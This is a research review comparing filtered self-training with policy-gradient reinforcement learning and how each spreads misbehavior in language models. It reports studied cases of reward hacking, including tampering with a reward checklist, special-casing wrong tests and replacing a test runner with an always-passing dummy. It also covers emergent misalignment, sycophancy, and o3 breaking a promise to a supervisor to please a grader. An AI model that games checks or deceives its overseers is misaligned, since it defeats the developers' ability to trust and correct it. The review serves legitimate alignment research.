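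With single attempts, two of the three runs stopped at the third task because too few episodes passed, and no model tampered with its reward. With repeated attempts, two of the three runs produced a model that tampered, though very rarely. The difference came from the sampling, since the original GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts at the fourth task but did so in 2% of the sequences of repeated attempts. A policy gradient limited to single attempts would have had the same sampling problem.

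The runs were small, and some of the training sets had about a dozen episodes. Every approved episode contained gaming, because these tasks have no honest way to pass. In ordinary training, most approved answers would be honest.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested the opposite case, in which every training answer is honest. They used short programming problems that came with test cases, one of them wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a model can pass everything only by cheating, for example by writing in a special case for that one input. The procedure had three steps:

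1. They sampled answers from GPT-4o-mini under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the problem) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers per problem to find honest ones, filtered out the remaining cheats with a language model as judge, and checked the results by hand. This left 146 answers.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those answers with the system prompt deleted.

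The trained model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind. In a second run, the system prompt stayed in place during training, and cheating fell, as one would expect from filtering out cheating samples.

Deleting the prompt made the data off-policy, because the model wrote the answers after being told to pass the tests at any cost, while the update changed how it behaves without that instruction. The final programs were honest, but the reasoning written before them often showed the instruction's influence. Half of the answers mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them.

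An example with invented numbers shows how fine-tuning on honest answers sampled with the system prompt can raise cheating. Suppose that without the prompt, the model reasons about passing the tests in 20% of its answers. It cheats in 40% of those and 5% of the rest, or 12% overall. If we keep only the honest answers, test-focused reasoning appears in about 14% of them, so training on them makes it rarer. Now suppose it appears in 50% of the honest answers sampled with the system prompt. Fine-tuning on these pushes the logit for test-focused reasoning by 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30, compared with about −0.06 for the honest answers sampled without the prompt. A model that reached 50% would cheat 22.5% of the time if nothing else changed. To bring cheating back to 12%, training would also have to cut the rate of cheating after such reasoning from 40% to 19%.

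REINFORCE with rewards of 1 for honest answers and 0 for cheats would push the model the same way if it deleted the same prompt and used no importance weights, so the result doesn't show a weakness peculiar to imitation. But developers who filter do often change the prompt, as STaR does with its hints.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the 146 answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated a lot before training. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why released models cheat. They also didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would be the obvious way to check whether the reasoning causes the cheating.

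### Filtering by approval

A filter that rewards persuasion is closer to the commercial case. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models each write two versions of a sales pitch, campaign message or social media post. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between the versions. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the majority's choices, which amounts to one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the audience as verifier. Afterwards GPT-4o compared the models' messages about new products, candidates and news stories with the source material. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each problem.

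| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 23.02 | 24.45 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behavior (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 7.78 | 6.64 |

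Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report a 57% rise in misrepresentation for Qwen, but this is an increase from roughly 9 pitches to 15 across 1,024 test products. Qwen's sales pitches also won barely more often after training, so it isn't clear that the audience was selecting for misrepresentation. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from fine-tuning alone, but El and Zou compare the trained models only with the originals and with a variant that also learned to predict the audience's comments.

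The largest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 41. Keeping one answer out of two can at most double a behavior's share of the training set, which would give about 34. With counts this small, the excess could be chance. If the excess is real, disinformation is more common in the fine-tuned model's posts than in its training data.

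Policy gradients respond to a bad verifier in the same way. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 20 rounds of GRPO raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Selection can also push two kinds of misbehavior in opposite directions. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained open models to misbehave, then trained them further with seven methods that make a model's answers more consistent. In one method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a separate ranking model picks the one to train on. Reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing the intended task, fell in 80% of the runs with this method. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, rose more often than it fell under all seven methods.

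Africa and Mani found that training on the model's own outputs without choosing among them explained much of the fall in the less stable kinds of misbehavior, so selection wasn't the main reason for the improvements. Selection and self-revision did contribute to the rise in sycophancy. They also proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases misbehavior if higher scores go with worse conduct, and reduces it if they go with better conduct. The loss on the chosen answers is the same in both cases, and drawing more answers strengthens the effect.

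### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the hazard is not limited to imitation.

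In the supervised version, researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a field such as health, law or car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote these answers itself, but it was prompted to get them wrong, so they weren't samples of its normal behavior. In the reinforcement learning version, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers during training, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. Both models became broadly misaligned. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

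A grader's score conveys far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify". The training may only need to strengthen something the model already learned from human text. If so, fine-tuning on filtered samples could strengthen it too.

Under reinforcement learning, models without prior safety training became much more misaligned than models with it, but under supervised fine-tuning, safety training made little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own samples. This fits the theory, because a safety-trained model rarely samples malicious answers that could be reinforced, whereas a fixed dataset includes them however rarely the model would produce them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning should resemble reinforcement learning in this respect,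 though the experiment doesn't test that directly. Because the two versions used different models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, the experiment also doesn't show which method is worse.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* (2026) comes closer, because Yudelson and Ivanov used the same two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, for both methods. They first trained the models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with many different loopholes, and both learned to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and on one set of tasks it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet this training produced essentially no misalignment on six tests of behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The same models became broadly misaligned under supervised fine-tuning of the kind Betley and colleagues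 had used.

This result does not by itself show that imitation is the more dangerous method, because the training answers also differed. The imitated answers came from outside and harmed the user, while the reinforced answers were cheats that the models had found for themselves. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reinforcement learning in the company's own programming environments can also produce broad misalignment. They had first trained their model on documents that described the available cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov left out this step, which they consider a possible reason for the different results.

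Two other experiments look more closely at who writes the training answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a teacher model misaligned, then had it train a well-behaved student on harmless prompts. They compared three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the student copied text written by the teacher.
- In off-policy distillation, it learned from the same text but matched the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token.
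- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.

The student picked up misalignment in all three cases. The two kinds of distillation transferred about equal amounts, and supervised fine-tuning transferred less. A model can therefore acquire another model's misalignment while training only on text it wrote itself. The amount of information the student received about the teacher's probabilities seems to have mattered more than which model wrote the text, although on-policy distillation needed much less of that information than off-policy distillation to transfer about as much misalignment.

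In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on obvious lies under a system prompt that presented lying as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The models behaved well on standard tests, but broad misalignment returned when the test prompt resembled the training prompt. It still returned, but less often, when the model had written the lies itself. The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning in both cases, so the form of the loss can't explain the difference.

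### Siding with the grader

The study of o3 by Højmark and colleagues still provides the strongest evidence about a large reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete its task only by breaking that promise. Before the test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another on invented documents about a grader that rewards honesty.

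| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming tests, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, so the rise wasn't just a general increase in sensitivity to other people's preferences.

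These are stages of a single run, and Højmark and colleagues had no model trained by filtered imitation on the same tasks to compare them with, so we can't tell whether expert iteration with the same graders would have had the same result. The calculation of how a disposition spreads through repeated filtering gives some reason to think it could. The test would work on such a model without changes, since it requires only a model and two sets of documents.

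### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains one model by both methods, with the same prompts, verifier and number of updates, and then measures misaligned behavior. It would be feasible with open models. The main comparisons could look like this:

| Version | Source of answers | Update | Compare with version 1 to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current model | Cross-entropy on approved answers | – |
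| 2 | Current model | REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and 0 | The form of the loss |
| 3 | Current model | As version 2, with a baseline | Training on failures |
| 4 | Starting model, one large batch | Cross-entropy on approved answers | Stale samples |
| 5 | Current model | Cross-entropy on randomly chosen answers | The verifier |

Versions 1 and 2 should give the same results once their updates have the same scale, because the equality then applies to them exactly. With its usual divisor, cross-entropy training can move the model about as far on a batch with two approvals as on a batch with forty. If both versions use the same divisor and the same random samples at every step, any difference beyond rounding error means the code has a bug. Running both with their usual divisors as well would show whether the difference in scale matters in practice.

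Every version should also start each round of training from its latest model. *Echo Chamber* (2025) compares expert iteration with PPO on small models. Expert iteration reached lower accuracy and shifted the models less strongly toward one answer format, and the researchers suspect this was because each round restarted from the original model. Restarting might also slow the spread of cheating, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute that to the loss function. For similar reasons, sampling and training must use the same system prompt.

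The number of updates matters as much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that broad misalignment from supervised fine-tuning appears after a model has nearly finished learning its task. Stopping early eliminated it while preserving 93% of task performance on average. A short filtering run might therefore look safer than a long policy-gradient run just because it is shorter. It would be best to test each version at many points in training, and to compare versions after equal numbers of updates and also at equal acceptance rates. Version 4 would probably need the comparison at equal acceptance rates most, since stale samples tend to limit how much the model improves.

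The tasks need a loophole that the starting model occasionally uses, say in 2% of its answers, because none of these methods can reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. They also need a hidden check that is stricter than the training check and never influences training. With the results of both checks for every answer, the experimenter could calculate how strongly cheating is associated with approval at each update, and use the covariance that Soubki and colleagues estimate to see how much of the growth in cheating comes from selection.

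Besides measuring cheating on the training tasks, the experiments should include unfamiliar tasks with other loopholes, the promise-breaking test with its two invented graders, and questions about unrelated subjects. Some of those questions should imitate the format of the training prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when it was instructed in a system prompt to format its answers as code.

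To distinguish a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 23,500 answers from each version. Each version also needs several training runs, because chance discoveries early in a run can decide what gets reinforced later. In the rerun of Denison's curriculum, three runs used identical settings and single attempts. Two stalled at the third task, while the other reached the fourth, where it trained on 342 falsified checklists.

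## Filtered self-training in released models

Developers of released models combine several kinds of training and rarely publish the data, so these models can't replace the missing experiment. The models' history does show how developers use the two methods in practice, and it includes a well-known case in which people who had studied a model closely were wrong about which method had produced it.

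### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes mode collapse in text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to programmers. "Mode collapse" means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few answers even where many would do. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often giving individual tokens a probability above 99%. When janus rewrote the middle of a reply and let the model continue, it usually ended with almost the same sentence as before.

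The model was just as predictable when janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its most likely answer by far was 97, whereas davinci, an older model that OpenAI had only pretrained, gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, didn't restore the variety. The replies barely changed at a temperature of 1.4 and turned into nonsense at 1.9.

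The essay's original title attributed the behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then use an algorithm such as PPO to train the language model to score higher on it. The guess was reasonable because reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety, and the model looked to janus more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator of text. Janus discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months, and none questioned the explanation.

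In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus quotes a note in which OpenAI said that the models it offered used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the published one. OpenAI's model index later identified the method as FeedME, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

So narrow, repetitive answers don't require a policy gradient, and experienced observers couldn't tell from the model's behavior which kind of training it had received. But the case doesn't show that copying human text causes mode collapse, because raters had selected part of the data. Suppose the noncommittal reply makes up 5% of answers to odd questions, and raters give it full marks 30% of the time and bolder replies full marks 3% of the time. The noncommittal reply would make up about 34% of the approved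 answers after one round and 84% after two.

Ratings are a less obvious explanation for the number 97, since a rater has no reason to prefer it to 61. A process like genetic drift could have favored it by chance, but we would need OpenAI's training data to check.

The case doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse either. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, told a reader that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, probably with very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, the fine-tuning may have copied their mode collapse. The mix also means that FeedME wasn't on-policy, so Hubinger and colleagues' comparison of it to a reinforcement learning update is accurate for the selection but only approximate for the gradient.

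Comparing text-davinci-002 with its successor didn't settle the question. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, according to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied output than base models. But a commenter on that essay thought text-davinci-003 was less varied than either text-davinci-002 or davinci. Text-davinci-003 may also have gone through FeedME before PPO, in which case the comparison shows the effect of adding PPO to filtering, not the difference between the two methods. Davinci was an imperfect baseline too, because text-davinci-002 belonged to the newer GPT-3.5 series.

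### Pipelines that combine the two methods

Later developers often used both methods on the same model. Meta trained the early versions of its Llama 2 chat models (2023) with rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone, and later versions with rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed by PPO. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller ones on its best answers. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) without PPO. In each of six rounds, it fine-tuned the model on the samples that a reward model ranked highest, then applied direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

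DeepSeek-R1 (2025) alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on a small set of worked examples and trained it with GRPO. It then sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, added other data, and fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed. DeepSeek also trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, using only supervised fine-tuning. However, a model trained by reinforcement learning had written most of this data, and DeepSeek had filtered those answers for correctness.

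*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, credits DeepSeek for the same pattern. After a stage of GRPO, the model's developers drew four answers per question from the trained model. They kept an answer only if it passed the reward check used in the GRPO stage and a language model judged its reasoning sound. They also favored questions on which the samples agreed, taking agreement as a sign that a correct answer wasn't a lucky guess. This left about a million examples.

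They then returned to the pretrained checkpoint, fine-tuned it on these examples and other data, and finished with more reinforcement learning. They restarted because the GRPO-trained model's answers had become too narrow. Restarting discards that model's parameters, but the new model can still learn, by imitation, any habit that appears in the old model's approved answers.

For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced one of its reinforcement learning stages with distillation. It first trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The final model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the specialists' probabilities for every possible next token. No verifier marked the answers in this last stage, but the specialists' probabilities already reflected what earlier verifiers had rewarded. On tasks without a simple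 check, the model being trained graded its own answers, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve both its answers and its grading.

Some developers run the same kind of distillation with policy-gradient code. In place of a reward, they give each token the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student gets ln 2, or about 0.69. This method has the form of reinforcement learning, but its purpose is to imitate a teacher, so calling it reinforcement learning can also mislead.

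DeepSeek-V4-Flash then helped to write the training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Two of the six, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, had no reinforcement learning stage and were fine-tuned on records of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, working through tasks. For the first 220 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the developers used all the records, including failures. For the last 50 billion, they lowered the learning rate and used only the successes. They therefore selected nearly a fifth of the data directly by outcome, and outcomes had already shaped the training of at least one of the two teachers.

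For the family's largest model, the developers trained five experts with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO. They then merged the experts and fine-tuned the merged model on 330 billion tokens. Its last training stage was therefore supervised fine-tuning, as it was for the two models that had no reinforcement learning.

The *K2-Horizon* developers also describe a mistake in their test environments. They gave agents a GitHub access token that at first also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks. If the verifier checked only the final result, both GRPO and fine-tuning on the successful attempts would reinforce copying those solutions.

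The term "rejection sampling" doesn't reliably indicate who wrote the answers either. *Marathoner* (2026) uses it for training one model on another's successes. Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs, and the developers fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 attempts that succeeded. If Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each program, about 26% succeeded, and a behavior could be up to 3.9 times as common in the training data as in Kimi K3's attempts.

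Developers can also select training data by criteria that have little to do with outcomes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a mix of public data and instructions written by people and by stronger models. The developers filtered their own part of this mix for quality, formatting and length before fine-tuning, and added a short stage of reinforcement learning. An answer's format and length don't depend on whether it worked, although a judgment of quality might.

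"Trained by supervised fine-tuning" describes the loss in one stage of training. It leaves out who wrote the answers, whether anyone removed the failures, and how the model that wrote them was trained. Textbooks also cause confusion by giving each method its own job. Lambert, for example, says that fine-tuning teaches format and basic instruction-following, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improves performance on checkable tasks. Fine-tuning did both jobs in the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

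### Selection by users

In these cases a developer chose the filter. Selection also happens unplanned, when users publish the answers that work. Corrêa and colleagues simulated this with a program that checked plans in place of the users. They had Qwen3 4B, a small open model, attempt 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (coordinating robots on Mars) and Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze). They then trained each new generation of the model on the valid plans from all earlier generations. The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks the models solved, averaged over three runs.

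| Domain | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Increase | Solved in all three runs, original → generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 154.0 | 196% | 5 → 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 205.6 | 401% | 1 → 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 | 196% | 9 → 60 |

The later models made fewer formatting errors and also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. The amount of written reasoning hardly changed, although it often grows during reinforcement learning. Corrêa and colleagues also ran the process for up to ten generations and saw no clear sign that the models got worse from training on their own output.

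The models were trained and tested on the same tasks, so memorization could explain part of the gain, but probably not most of it. The fifth Blocksworld generation was trained on solutions to 356 tasks but solved only about 154 in total, so it failed more than half of the tasks whose solutions were in its training data. Even the best models failed almost 80% of the tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues worry that in real deployment, this implicit reward could work against safety training. Developers can try to build safety constraints into an explicit reward, but nobody writes down the rule by which users decide what to share. That rule depends on what users choose, which may differ from what they say they want. Bias could also build up over generations if the people or tools that check the answers are biased or manipulated.

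Their proof linking the procedure to REINFORCE covers very little of the experiment. The fifth Blocksworld generation had 356 traces, meaning plans with the reasoning that led to them. The researchers set aside a tenth for validation and trained on the rest twice, one trace at a time, which comes to about 640 updates. In the main text, they describe each generation as a continuation of the last, but according to the appendix, they restarted from the original model every time. If the appendix is right, only the first update could be on-policy, and only if it used a trace from the original model.

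The proof also omits the rule of keeping only the shortest plan for each task. Under that rule, a task the models solved once counted as much as one they solved in every generation, and a plan stayed in the training set until a later generation found a shorter one.

The safety argument, though, assumes only that users' choices affect what the next model learns, so it doesn't depend on the proof. The experiment supports that assumption. Without filtering, the Blocksworld models improved much less, even though the fifth generation trained on 4,017 traces instead of 356.

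Corrêa and colleagues didn't test whether the selection would make a model less safe. The program checked plans against formal rules, and they didn't measure refusals, honesty or any other aim of safety training. Real users also share answers for reasons other than correctness. Suppose people post 6% of the answers that flatter them and 2% of the rest. If 10% of a model's answers are flattering, 25% of the posted ones will be.

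The effect on the next model would depend on how many such posts end up in its training data. On the web, they are mixed with a great deal of human writing and the output of other companies' models, so the effect could be much weaker than in the simulation. It would be stronger if a developer fine-tuned directly on conversations that users had rated highly. But that developer could first measure what the ratings select for, by comparing how often flattery, false claims and unsafe advice appear in the highly rated answers and in the rest.
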